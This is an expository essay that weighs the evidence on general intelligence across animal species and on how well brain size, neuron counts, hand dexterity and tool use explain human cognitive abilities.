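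Some species rank differently on different tasks. Spotted hyenas match the larger monkeys and apes in social tasks, but nobody has shown that they are especially clever at anything else. Marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys on social tasks but worse on physical ones. New Caledonian crows and chimpanzees are famous for using tools, but Huber notes that neither has a clear, experimentally proven advantage in general cognition over close relatives that do not habitually use tools (the carrion crow and the bonobo, respectively). A general ranking of primates therefore seems real across the range from lemurs to great apes, but much less reliable among closely related species.

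Studies that test individuals of several species on the same tasks have mostly found no general factor, though they should be the best way to connect the two kinds of evidence. One tested 23 great apes of four species, and another combined scores from 99 apes and monkeys of seven species on 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual animals' scores are too noisy and that the species were too similar for a general difference to show.

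Another explanation, from Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues, is that some tasks are so easy for one species that nearly all its members get full marks. When they compared children with chimpanzees and dropped the tasks on which the children barely varied, the children's lead became more concentrated in the tasks most closely related to g. With only three tasks left, the correlation was almost perfect. Burkart and colleagues say that this solves the puzzle, but three points are weak evidence, because three pairs of unrelated numbers will correlate above 0.9 about one time in seven.

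### Instincts and automatic skills

A species can have general learning ability and many specialised skills at once. Burkart and colleagues explain this by distinguishing built-in (primary) modules from learned (secondary) ones. Kittens' hunting response to small moving objects is a primary module. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not, so this habit must be learned.

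A learned skill looks much like an instinct once it is automatic, so researchers need to know how the animal acquired it. One way to find out is to raise animals in a different group or with a different species. Young macaques that grew up in a different social setting changed how readily they made peace after fights, a habit biologists usually consider typical of a species.

Secondary modules can also hide a general factor. Suppose two chimpanzees learn equally fast, but one has spent years cracking nuts and the other has spent them fishing for termites. Each will beat the other at its own speciality, so their scores will not rise and fall together, even though the same general ability produced both skills. This is a reasonable point, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can count positive correlations as support and blame their absence on specialisation. To address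 this, Burkart and colleagues propose testing animals that grew up in similar conditions and leaving out tasks, such as tool use, that depend heavily on practice.

Ivo Jacobs and Peter Gärdenfors object that the line between general and specialised processes is not so sharp. A kitten can wait for the right moment to pounce and remember where it last saw its prey, so even hunting, a supposedly fixed skill, draws on self-control and working memory. Burkart and colleagues reply that they never meant to draw a strict division.

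### What the general factor might be

Most of the other commentators accept that scores often correlate but disagree about why. As with human tests, a general factor can arise without a single cause. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch propose an explanation that would apply to almost any animal. Random changes to a complex system usually damage it, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to make all of them worse. Animals with more harmful mutations would then score lower on everything, even if their abilities were entirely separate. Ruben Arslan and colleagues add that human test scores also correlate with health and height, which would make sense if the body's general condition were part of the cause.

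Burkart and colleagues reply that a health effect should produce correlations among all abilities, including the built-in ones, whereas a general learning capacity should produce weaker correlations among built-in abilities. That would be a good test, but they cite no one who has run it. The training experiment in mice is more useful for now, because working-memory practice does not remove mutations. But the experiment was small, and Arslan's group points out that researchers still dispute whether such training has broad effects in people.

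Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea suspect that the factor is speed of learning by association. Most animal tests, whether they involve colours or places, require the animal to learn by trial and error what leads to a reward. An animal that forms such links quickly will do well on all of these tests without reasoning. Van Horik and Lea propose adding tests in which the animal first learns a rule to a fixed standard and then faces a single new case. Burkart and colleagues welcome the proposal. The mice that ruled out familiar items are some evidence that the factor involves more than association. But even if van Horik and Lea are right, an animal that learns quickly about smells, places and dangers has a general capacity to learn, though a more modest one than the word "intelligence" suggests.

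Motivation is a bigger concern in primate studies than in mouse studies. Female marmosets and tamarins solve more problems than males in some experiments, but the males are more easily distracted. When researchers controlled for attention to the test, the males did just as well. Burkart and colleagues concede that studies of general factors in primates have not controlled for things like motivation and anxiety.

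Human g is so hard to dismiss because it predicts how well people do in life. Animal researchers lack comparable evidence, which Locurto considers a critical gap. The few studies that have looked for it conflict. In a study of 21 male bowerbirds, which build elaborate structures to attract mates, birds with higher general scores mated more, but a study of 11 others found no such link.

Some general processes may also not show up in a general factor at all. Marc Hauser gives the examples of analogy and the concept of sameness, which are useful in many domains but have not usually been linked to general intelligence by researchers. Even ducklings show some grasp of "same" and "different" through imprinting, the rapid early learning of what to follow. An ability that all ducklings share equally would not show up in a general factor, so the absence of such a factor would not prove that a species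 has no general abilities.

Burkart and colleagues agree that a first factor is not enough to establish general intelligence, but they argue that if the factor passes further tests, how the correlations arose no longer matters. That is fair if the question is whether animals have broad abilities. The origin of the correlations still matters for the view that intelligence is a single capacity, because several separate capacities could also rise and fall together.

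### Are humans the only general learners?

A more direct approach is to teach an animal something in one setting and see whether it can use what it learned in another. Burkart and colleagues recommend such experiments and note that nobody has yet checked whether the individual rodents and primates that are best at this also have the highest general scores. Comparisons of food-hiding birds and other species show that an ability sometimes carries over fully to a new purpose, sometimes partly and sometimes not at all.

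Irene Pepperberg, who studies grey parrots, describes one that learned to say "none" when two objects had nothing in common, or no difference, in the features she asked about. Without further training, it later used the word when two objects did not differ in size, and then when no group in a collection had the number of objects she asked for. A fixed response to the original question would not have produced the later answers, though we cannot learn about differences among parrots from one bird. Pepperberg also points to crows and their relatives, which can plan ahead and wait for a better reward. Parrots that hide no food succeed at the same tasks, which is evidence against explaining these abilities as a special adaptation for hiding food.

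Octopuses are even further from humans. Most are solitary and short-lived, yet Kay Holekamp and Risto Miikkulainen note that they use tools, play and recognise individual people. All this suggests that flexible learning evolved more than once.

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand think that one general ability, deciding when to stop and think, may still be unique to humans. In their example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About 65% of students in one sample gave the tempting answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5. But this evidence concerns differences among people, so it does not show that apes or crows never check a first impulse, and the self-control experiments suggest that some animals can at least hold one back.

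There is strong evidence that some other species can learn many kinds of task, moderate evidence that individual mice differ in a general learning ability, and weak evidence that any animal owes its range to a single capacity. The range of tasks other species can learn rules out the popular version of the single-capacity view, in which people have a general faculty and animals have only instincts. It is consistent with Cantlon and Piantadosi's version, in which humans have much more of a capacity that other primates share. It is also consistent with the package view, but defenders of that view cannot attribute general learning to language or skilled hands, since mice have some of it without either.

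## How much does brain size explain?

Brain weight alone does not explain why humans learn more than other animals. A human brain weighs around 1,350 g, but an elephant's is more than three times as heavy and a sperm whale's is nearly six times as heavy. Mice learn many kinds of task with brains that weigh about half a gram. An explanation based on brain size needs a measure on which humans come first and which also predicts ability in other animals.

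### Brains and bodies

Humans do not rank first when brain weight is divided by body weight, the simplest correction for body size. The reasoning behind the correction is that a larger body needs a larger brain to run it. A human brain is about 2% of body weight. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, puts the brain of a 20 g mouse at 0.6 g, or 3%. Mosaic's *Does Brain Size Matter?* reports 2.7% for marmosets, small monkeys not known for high intelligence. Shrews and squirrels also have higher ratios than humans, according to Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind*. Brain weight rises more slowly than body weight from small species to large ones, so a high ratio mostly reflects a small body.

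In 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison proposed a better correction, the encephalisation quotient (EQ). It divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its body mass, with both in grams:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Surface area grows as the two-thirds power of volume. An animal eight times as heavy as another of the same shape has four times the skin area, and under the formula its expected brain weight is also four times as great. For a human of 70 kg, or 70,000 g, the cube root of the weight in grams is 41.2, its square is about 1,700, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain weight of 204 g. The actual brain, at 1,350 g, is 6.6 times as heavy, which writers usually round to 7.

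The table applies the formula to five species. The human, chimpanzee and macaque weights come from *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)*. The capuchin weights come from a standard set of primate measurements that the anatomist Heinz Stephan and colleagues published in 1981.

| Species | Brain | Body | Brain as share of body | Expected brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
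| Human | 1,350 g | 70 kg | 1.9% | 204 g | 6.6 |
| Capuchin monkey | 71 g | 3.1 kg | 2.3% | 26 g | 2.8 |
| Chimpanzee | 382 g | 46 kg | 0.8% | 154 g | 2.5 |
| Rhesus macaque | 88 g | 7.8 kg | 1.1% | 47 g | 1.9 |
| Mouse | 0.6 g | 20 g | 3.0% | 0.9 g | 0.7 |

Humans have by far the highest encephalization quotient (EQ), which is why the measure became popular. But the capuchin has a higher EQ than the chimpanzee, although great apes beat every group of monkeys in the laboratory rankings. Even with a 400 g brain, a chimpanzee would still have an EQ of only 2.6. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel describes a worse mismatch in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009). Capuchins have much higher EQs than gorillas but rank below them in cognitive tests.

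EQ goes wrong here because it is a ratio of actual to expected brain size. If the expected brain is what an animal needs to run its body, the capuchin has about 45 g to spare and the chimpanzee about 228 g, five times as much. There is no obvious reason why a smaller surplus should support more thinking just because the animal is smaller. The ranking also depends on which brain weight is used. The capuchin brain in Herculano-Houzel's own data weighs only 52 g, which at the same body weight would give an EQ of 2.0 and rank the capuchin below the chimpanzee.

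EQ also depends on which species a researcher uses to calculate expected brain size. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports that humans score about 7 against mammals in general but about 3 against other primates. Herculano-Houzel compared humans with a sample of monkeys and prosimians (lemurs, bushbabies and their relatives) and found that the human brain differs from its expected size by only 10%. She suggests that great apes have oversized bodies, not that humans have oversized brains for a primate.

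Recent work has undermined the formula itself. A fixed power such as two-thirds gives a straight line when brain and body weight are plotted on logarithmic scales. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, fitted 1,504 mammal species and found a curve instead. The same proportional increase in body mass comes with roughly 44% less brain growth in the largest mammals than in the smallest, so straight-line formulas make big animals' brains look too small for their bodies. In December 2025 the same team reported a similar curve across 4,679 species, from insects to whales, in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*. For the sperm whale, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg and the curve predicts about 7 kg. The real brain weighs 7.8 kg, a third below the first estimate and slightly above the second.

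### Absolute size

Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007) tested which of eight measures of brain size best predicted their laboratory rankings of primates. The size of the whole brain and the size of the neocortex (the large outer part of the brain in mammals) both predicted the rankings well, but the measures that controlled for body size did not. The researchers were surprised that the whole brain did as well as the neocortex, since people often describe the neocortex as the thinking part.

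In *Bigger Is Smarter!*, a Grand Valley State University statement about the study, Deaner says that larger animals probably need some extra brain to handle more nerve traffic, but that it is a mistake to correct *completely* for body size. Without any correction, we would expect elephants and whales to be smarter than people, and men, who have larger brains on average, to have higher IQs than women, which they don't.

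*A farewell to EQ* offers a way to work out how much to correct for body size. Males and females of the same species presumably have about the same intelligence, so where one sex is much larger, the difference in their brains shows how much brain the extra body needs. In primates, this method gives a power of about 0.27 instead of 0.67, so an animal eight times as heavy needs only 1.75 times as much brain. With the new power, the weights in the table give the chimpanzee 2.6 times the capuchin's score and the human about three times the chimpanzee's. That order matches the test results and is close to the one raw brain weight gives.

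Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals of 36 species, including non-primates, on two tasks. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else, and failed if it went back to the old place. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then met a transparent one, and failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and the size of a species' social group was a poor one.

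This is the largest experiment in favour of absolute brain size, but it supports a narrower claim than the number of species suggests. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that the results reveal little about how self-control evolved, because holding back a reach is much simpler than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, a 2025 reanalysis of the same data, finds that the link with brain size holds only among monkeys and apes. Monkeys and apes were also the only group to do better than chance in the task with the moved food. The other groups' failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison included only three species of bird and one of rodent. Still, MacLean's study, much like Deaner's, is good evidence that bigger-brained monkeys and apes do better, but it provides little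 evidence about anything else.

Birds are the main problem for explanations based on absolute brain size. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds do as well as great apes on the cylinder task, though a raven's brain weighs about 14 g. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that great tits, whose brains weigh less than a gram, also do well on it.

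### Counting neurons

Two brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons, so weight may be a poor measure of whatever does the thinking. Until the 2000s, hardly anyone could compare neuron counts, because neurons are packed unevenly and counting them in thin slices takes a long time. In 2005, Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent found a quicker method. They dissolve a piece of brain into a uniform soup that leaves the cell nuclei intact, stain the neurons' nuclei, count them in a few small samples, and scale up to estimate the total.

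The counts showed that primates pack neurons much more densely than rodents do. In rodents, neurons get larger as they get more numerous, so a brain with ten times the neurons weighs 35 times as much, compared with only 11 times as much in primates. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain of about 35 kg. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75 g brain with 1.6 billion neurons, of which 0.3 billion are in the cerebral cortex. The capuchin's 52 g brain has 3.7 billion, with 1.1 billion in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel thinks this difference explains why the capuchin is so much more capable than a rodent with a bigger brain.

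*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, among other things. The elephant had about 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, compared with an average of about four in other mammals. The researchers suspect that the extra neurons are used for the trunk or for communicating by very low sounds. The elephant's cortex is twice as heavy as a human's but contains only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex.

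The team takes this as support for the idea that ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. They had earlier proposed counting neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined, and by that measure elephants have three times as many as humans. Leaving out the cerebellum may well be right, given how unusual the elephant's is, but the team did so after seeing the elephant count. The revised idea needs to be tested on another animal with a very large brain.

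Long-finned pilot whales may have more neurons in their neocortex than people do. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that they have about 37 billion, using the older method of counting neurons in thin samples of tissue and multiplying by the volume of the cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) cites an average of 21 billion for people by similar methods, which gives the whale nearly twice as many. Extrapolating from rodents, Herculano-Houzel had expected a false killer whale, a close relative with a 3.65 kg brain, to have about 3 billion. Differences between the species can't explain a gap of more than ten to one. Counting the neurons in a whole pilot whale cortex by her method would help considerably to resolve it.

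If the pilot whale figure is right, the number of cortical neurons can't be enough by itself to produce human abilities. Neuron count combined with signal speed might still explain them. Scientific American notes that whales and elephants have thinner insulation around their nerve fibres than primates do, and that signals have further to travel in their large brains, so each neuron may contribute less. The whales may also be cleverer than anyone has shown, since it is difficult to give them the tests that psychologists give to monkeys.

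Neuron counts are a better guide than brain size to the intelligence of birds. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds roughly to the cortex, and 1.9 billion in a blue-and-yellow macaw's. A raven has about as many neurons there as a capuchin monkey, whose brain weighs four times as much. Cantlon and Piantadosi say crows perform so much like primates because their brains are densely packed with neurons, and that theories built on one special human adaptation don't explain the resemblance.

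Neuron counts still fit the results only loosely. Judging by their brain size, gorillas have a third as many neurons as people, which would put about 5 billion in the cortex. Ravens match great apes on the cylinder task with a quarter of that number. Parrots do worse than their neuron counts would predict. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that macaws and grey parrots, which have plenty of neurons, did much worse on the cylinder task than crows, though they improved quickly with practice. Relatives of these parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, so the cylinder task may be a poor test of self-control. If so, it is also poor evidence of self-control when big-brained apes pass it, and half of MacLean's evidence comes from this task.

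### Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

Herculano-Houzel used the way neuron counts increase with brain size in other primates to calculate that a primate with a 1.5 kg brain should have 93 billion neurons. A rodent brain of the same size would have 12 billion. Her group then counted 86 billion in human brains of that weight. She concluded that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. She concluded that its cortex is ordinary too, since it has 19% of the brain's neurons, about the same share as in many other mammals.

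The estimate of 86 billion neurons is much less certain than you would expect for such a famous number, because it is an average of only four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely calculates that four brains can only place the true average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study to use the method on whole human brains found an average of 67 billion in five elderly women, which places the true average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has explained why the two studies disagree. The women's brains were lighter, but by Herculano-Houzel's rule they should still have had about 81 billion neurons.

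Her own figures for the cortex are further from the rule's prediction. The rule predicts 25 billion neurons, and the men had 16 billion, a shortfall of more than a third that she describes as slight. Every count is at or below what the rule predicts, so the counts don't support the idea that humans have an unusually dense brain. They are also far above what a rodent brain of the same size would have, so "scaled-up primate brain" is right as a rough description.

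It describes what the brain is made of but doesn't explain how the brain got so large. Venditti and colleagues estimate that brain size relative to body size changed 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than at the background rate for mammals. This rapid growth continued a trend toward larger relative brain size that primates had followed for over 55 million years. Brains grew on more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, while bodies grew on fewer than 65%.

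#### The prefrontal cortex

A scaled-up brain could still have extra room in one important region, and the usual candidate is the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) compared brain scans and found that the prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter is 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and 1.9 times as large as in macaques. The prefrontal share of the white matter underneath, which is mostly connecting fibres, was 1.7 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees.

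*No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), however, found about 8% of cortical neurons in the prefrontal region in both humans and other primates. This result and findings that the region is larger in humans could both be correct, because a region can take up more space without having a larger share of the neurons, and because researchers disagree about where the prefrontal cortex begins. *The prefrontal cortex*, a 2023 review, reports both results and still describes the human region's growth as outstanding.

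The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because humans would have about fifteen times as many prefrontal neurons as capuchins even if the proportion had never changed. Eight per cent of a human's 16 billion neurons is about 1.3 billion, while 8% of a capuchin's 1.1 billion is under 90 million. The extra white matter is more interesting, since it suggests that human evolution further increased this region's connections with others. Cantlon and Piantadosi see the growth of the prefrontal cortex as the continuation of a trend that began in an ancestor shared with other apes, and think it may be a side effect of selection for more neurons overall.

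#### Making neurons for longer

A small change in development can add many neurons. Early in pregnancy, the cells that will form the cortex divide to make more cells like themselves, and only later turn into neurons. One more round of division before they switch would double the number of neurons. Humans have roughly three times as many neurons as gorillas, and fewer than two extra rounds would produce that difference.

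Human fetuses make cortical neurons for longer than other primate fetuses do. Geneticists have found genes, unique to humans and their extinct relatives, that help to delay the point at which dividing cells turn into neurons. In 2018 two teams, led by David Haussler and Pierre Vanderhaeghen, described a group of these genes called NOTCH2NL, which arose when an older gene was copied. When Haussler's team deleted the genes from human cells and grew small pieces of brain-like tissue, the cells turned into neurons too early.

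These genes affect the cortex broadly, as we would expect if evolution selected for a larger brain rather than a particular skill. But the enlargement may be uneven. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* (2021) links a longer period of neuron production to the upper layers of the cortex in particular, which form last and contain many of the cells that connect one cortical area to another. More growth is also not always better, since people with extra copies of the stretch of chromosome that includes NOTCH2NL often have large heads and a higher risk of autism and developmental delay.

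### Small brains in the human family

*Homo naledi* is the hardest species to reconcile with the idea that brains grew steadily larger throughout human evolution. It lived in southern Africa between about 335,000 and 236,000 years ago, when other humans already had brains close to the modern size. Its brain was only 465 to 610 ml, at most 60% larger than a chimpanzee's. The shape of its skull suggests that its frontal lobes were organised much like ours.

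What we can learn about intelligence from *Homo naledi* depends on what the species could do. Lee Berger, whose team discovered the fossils, argues that these people carried their dead deep into a cave and buried them. Other researchers dispute that the bones were in graves, and nobody has found stone tools that clearly belonged to the species. If Berger is right, a brain about a third the size of ours was enough for behaviour that anthropologists had credited only to large-brained humans. For now, we can safely conclude that a small-brained human species could survive alongside larger-brained ones for a long time. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, is better evidence against a strict size requirement, because its brain was only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's and archaeologists found stone tools with its remains.

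### What is left of the claim

Among monkeys and apes, species with larger brains in absolute terms learn and solve problems better, and correcting fully for body size makes the prediction worse. When rodents, elephants and birds are included, the number of neurons in the cortex or its equivalent is a better guide than brain weight, though the pilot whale may be a serious exception. These findings do not extend to differences among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the number of cortical neurons varies by a factor of two or more from person to person, and Herculano-Houzel warns against using her results to rank people by head size.

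Even this version leaves most of the human lead unexplained. Herculano-Houzel estimates that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. Gorillas outperform baboons in laboratory tests, but the two species live in broadly similar ways in the wild, and neither builds boats or grows crops. Humans, with a similar threefold increase over gorillas, have built cities and spacecraft.

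She replies that neurons work in combination, so ability may grow exponentially with their number, or jump when it passes some threshold. But tripling the neurons multiplies the possible pairs by nine at both steps, so the number of combinations is not enough, and something else must be different about the second step. It could be a threshold, as Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect, or something that came with the larger brain, such as language or better hands. Primates with big brains also tend to have long thumbs.

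## How much do hands and tool-making explain?

The human brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection should enlarge a brain only where the benefit of extra thinking outweighs the energy it uses. Hands could increase that benefit. A monkey that works out that a shell contains a nut gains nothing unless it can open the shell. If it has good hands, a slightly better plan gets it slightly more food. Tools increase the reward for planning, because the animal has to choose a suitable stone, and perhaps carry it to the tree, before it can eat. On this argument, better hands increase the benefit of a larger brain, which in turn makes the hands more useful.

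Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues (2016), in *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*, looked for signs of this feedback loop in 36 primate species. They recorded zoo animals handling food 962 times and sorted the actions into eight levels of difficulty. An action ranked as harder than another if nearly all the species that managed it also managed the other. Moving the fingers separately was harder than moving them together, and handling two objects was harder than handling one. Species with larger brains for their body weight reached higher levels, as did species that do well in the laboratory. Across 15 groups of closely related species, handling scores and Deaner's rankings shared about 55% of their variance.

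The team also watched people eat in a cafeteria at the University of Zurich. The diners averaged 5.40, higher than any other species and above the 4.98 that the trend in other primates predicts for a human-sized brain. Heldstab and colleagues argue that if social life alone had enlarged the human brain, people should be clumsier than their brain size predicts. But the excess is small, and the diners presumably had knives and forks, which may have raised their score.

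The loop does not seem to operate in all mammals. An earlier study of carnivores found no link between brain size and skill with the forepaws, perhaps because the shape of a paw leaves little room for improvement. Good hands may be one way to make a large brain useful, but there must be others, since whales evolved enormous brains with only flippers.

### Thumbs and brains

Fossils preserve bones but not behaviour, so studying dexterity in extinct species requires a skeletal sign of it. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) uses thumb length, which it compares with brain size in 95 living and fossil primate species. A thumb that is long relative to the fingers can meet their tips more easily, which helps in picking up and turning small objects. Across 41 species, the team confirmed that those with longer thumbs can move a small object held between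 thumb and index finger through a greater range.

They measured the palm bones at the base of the thumb and index finger and fitted an equation of this form:

log(thumb) = a + b × log(index finger) + c × log(brain)

Including the index finger corrects for the size of the hand, and so largely for the size of the animal. The estimate of c was about 0.12. Because the equation uses logarithms, if two species have index fingers of the same length and one has a brain twice as large, its thumb should be about 9% longer (2^0.12 ≈ 1.09).

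The 95 species are not independent pieces of evidence, but an ordinary regression would treat them as if they were. Suppose one ancestor with a large brain and a long thumb left twenty descendant species, and another with a small brain and a short thumb left twenty more. If little changed afterwards, the forty species would show a very strong correlation, even though brains and thumbs had diverged together only once. A phylogenetic regression uses the family tree to correct for this. The more history two species share, the more similarly they are expected to depart from the fitted line, so one ancient split is not counted as forty separate results. Because the tree itself is uncertain, Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 versions of it. The link between thumb length and brain size was statistically significant on every one.

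The link between longer thumbs and larger brains remained when the team left out all six hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees), and c was only slightly lower. Five of the six hominins had exceptionally long thumbs for the length of their fingers. When the team also accounted for brain size, only *Australopithecus sediba*, a small-brained species from southern Africa, still stood out. The human thumb is about as long as we would expect in a primate with such a large brain.

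Tool use does not explain the link between hands and brains either. The 28 living species seen using tools have thumbs no longer than those of the other species, whether or not the comparison controls for brain size. Heldstab's team did find more complex handling in tool users, but tool use explained only about an eighth of the variation in complexity between species, and their scale already ranks working on a fruit with a stick as highly complex. Skilled food handling in general is a better candidate.

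Baker and colleagues expected the link between thumb length and brain size to involve both the neocortex and the cerebellum, since both help the eyes guide the hands. In the 49 species with suitable data, those with longer thumbs tended to have a larger neocortex, but thumb length was not linked to cerebellum size. Heldstab and colleagues had found the same pattern for food handling. Both results are tentative because the samples are small and species with a large neocortex also tend to have a large cerebellum, which makes the effects of the two regions hard to separate. Neither study shows what the extra neocortex does. The neocortex contains areas that control the fingers as well as areas used for planning and reasoning, so some of the extra tissue may mainly control the thumb. Baker and colleagues do not treat brain size as a measure of general cognitive ability.

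The regression cannot show which trait drove the other, because the team could equally have predicted brain size from thumb length instead of thumb length from brain size. Longer thumbs may have made larger brains worthwhile, or brains may have grown for some other reason and made longer thumbs worthwhile. Correcting for the family tree also does not rule out a third cause, such as life on the ground. Animals that don't need their hands to hold on to branches can use both hands on food, and Heldstab's team found more complex handling in ground-living species than in tree-living species with brains of the same size.

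### The fossil hand and the first stone tools

Fossils can show the order of events, at least in our own lineage. In *The evolution of human and ape hand proportions*, Almécija, Smaers and Jungers (2015) compared the hands of living monkeys, apes and people with those of fossil species to estimate what the ancestors' hands were like. They concluded that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had fingers of moderate length. Chimpanzees and orangutans separately evolved longer ones, probably for hanging from branches, while the human hand changed rather little. In their view, the changes in the human hand probably came with walking on two legs, and "almost certainly" before people made stone tools regularly. Many biologists had assumed instead that the common ancestor had a hand like a chimpanzee's, with long fingers and a short thumb, and that stone tool-making reshaped it.

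This agrees with the thumb study more than it may appear. With c at 0.12, a tripling of brain size with no change in finger length corresponds to a thumb only 14% longer, so a small change in the hand could accompany a very large change in the brain.

*Ardipithecus ramidus*, a hominin that lived 4.4 million years ago, had a thumb about as short relative to its fingers as a gorilla's or a gibbon's. By about two million years ago, *Australopithecus sediba* had a hand with human proportions, though its brain was not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Biomechanical models suggest that its long thumb pressed against the fingers less efficiently than ours does, so it may not have been especially dexterous.

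The oldest reported stone tools come from Lomekwi in Kenya and are about 3.3 million years old, though some researchers question the date. Hominins were certainly striking sharp flakes from stones by 2.6 million years ago, when their brains were about a third the size of ours. Nobody knows who made the Lomekwi tools. *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the skeleton Lucy, lived in East Africa at the time, but Baker and colleagues cite an analysis of the joint at the base of its little finger, which found that the species most likely could not make stone tools.

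The hand had nearly reached its modern proportions, and stone tools had appeared, before most of the growth of the human brain. We would expect this order if hands and tools made larger brains worthwhile. It also shows that our ancestors did not need a nearly human brain to flake stone. But brains stayed small for hundreds of thousands of years after the first tools, and later hominins made much the same kind of handaxe for over a million years. Hands changed little while invention sped up enormously, so hands cannot explain the increase.

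### Tools without hands, and hands with few tools

Tool-making does not require hands. New Caledonian crows use their beaks and feet to make hooks for pulling out prey and to cut strips from pandanus leaves, in shapes that differ between populations. Using tools does not always bring a wider understanding of objects. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes a comparison in which woodpecker finches, which use tools, did no better on physical problems than a related finch that does not. New Caledonian crows did better in the same comparison, but a wider advantage is still unproven.

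Capable hands do not guarantee many kinds of tool either. Almécija and colleagues found that capuchins and geladas overlap with humans in the length of their thumbs relative to their fingers. Geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, use their hands mostly to pluck grass. Capuchins use tools more often and in more varied ways than other monkeys, according to Cummins-Sebree and Fragaszy (2005). In their experiments, capuchins discovered what canes were good for by handling them, and tamarins did not. Yet wild capuchins use few kinds of tool, and even a chimpanzee community has no more than a few dozen.

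More dexterous hands can even go with less planning. *The interface between morphology and action planning* (2021) describes an experiment in which monkeys picked up cups containing food, with some of the cups upside down. Squirrel monkeys, which cannot grip precisely, often turned a hand over before grasping an upside-down cup. The more dexterous capuchins often grasped it in the usual way. An animal with clumsy hands may have to plan further ahead because it cannot easily correct a bad grip.

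People also use tools to make other tools, which other animals hardly ever do. For example, they use a hammerstone to strike a sharp flake, then use the flake to sharpen a stick, and each step makes something that bare hands could not. Chimpanzees usually shape their probes with their hands and teeth. New Caledonian crows can use one stick to fetch another, but they don't use the first to reshape the second. An ape's hands are good enough for at least the first step. Kanzi, a captive bonobo, learned from people to strike flakes from stone and cut cord with them, though nobody has reported wild bonobos doing this. Wild apes seem to lack the idea, or a reliable way to pass it on.

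### The trap tube

Psychologists use the trap tube to find out whether an animal understands why its tool works. Food lies inside a horizontal tube with a hole in the floor and a small trap below the hole. The animal has to get the food out of one end without moving it across the hole. It could succeed by understanding that things fall or by learning a simpler rule, so researchers give any animal that succeeds altered versions of the task.

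In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli gave four capuchins 140 trials each with a tube that contained a trap. All four could already push food out of a plain tube with a stick. Three never did better than chance. The fourth eventually succeeded 95% of the time, but further tests showed that it was following a rule about distance. When the trap is in the middle, pushing from the end farther from the food always works, so the monkey can ignore the trap. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) found that two chimpanzees learned the task without such a rule, while the others failed.

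Those failures depended heavily on the stick. Seed, Call and colleagues (2009), in *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, gave eight chimpanzees a version that needed no tool, and all eight learned to avoid the trap within 100 trials. One then solved two further tasks that looked nothing like the first. Voelter and Call, in *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, also describe how apes improve dramatically when they do not have to use a tool. Keeping track of a stick probably takes attention that the ape could otherwise give to the trap. This fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's prediction that other primates fall behind as they have more information to handle. It also suggests that better hands alone would not help these apes much, since their hands are already good enough when the problem has fewer parts.

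Crows show a different limit. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews experiments in which three of six New Caledonian crows learned to keep food out of a trap in a tube. They then solved the same problem on a table with a hole in it, a switch that apes using tools often fail to make. But they failed when the tube had two holes and only one had a bottom that could trap the food. They had apparently learned to keep food away from holes without working out what happens to things that fall in. In another task, crows that had learned to press a platform with their beaks began dropping objects on it when it was out of reach. They did not prefer heavy objects to light ones, though only the heavy ones could trigger it.

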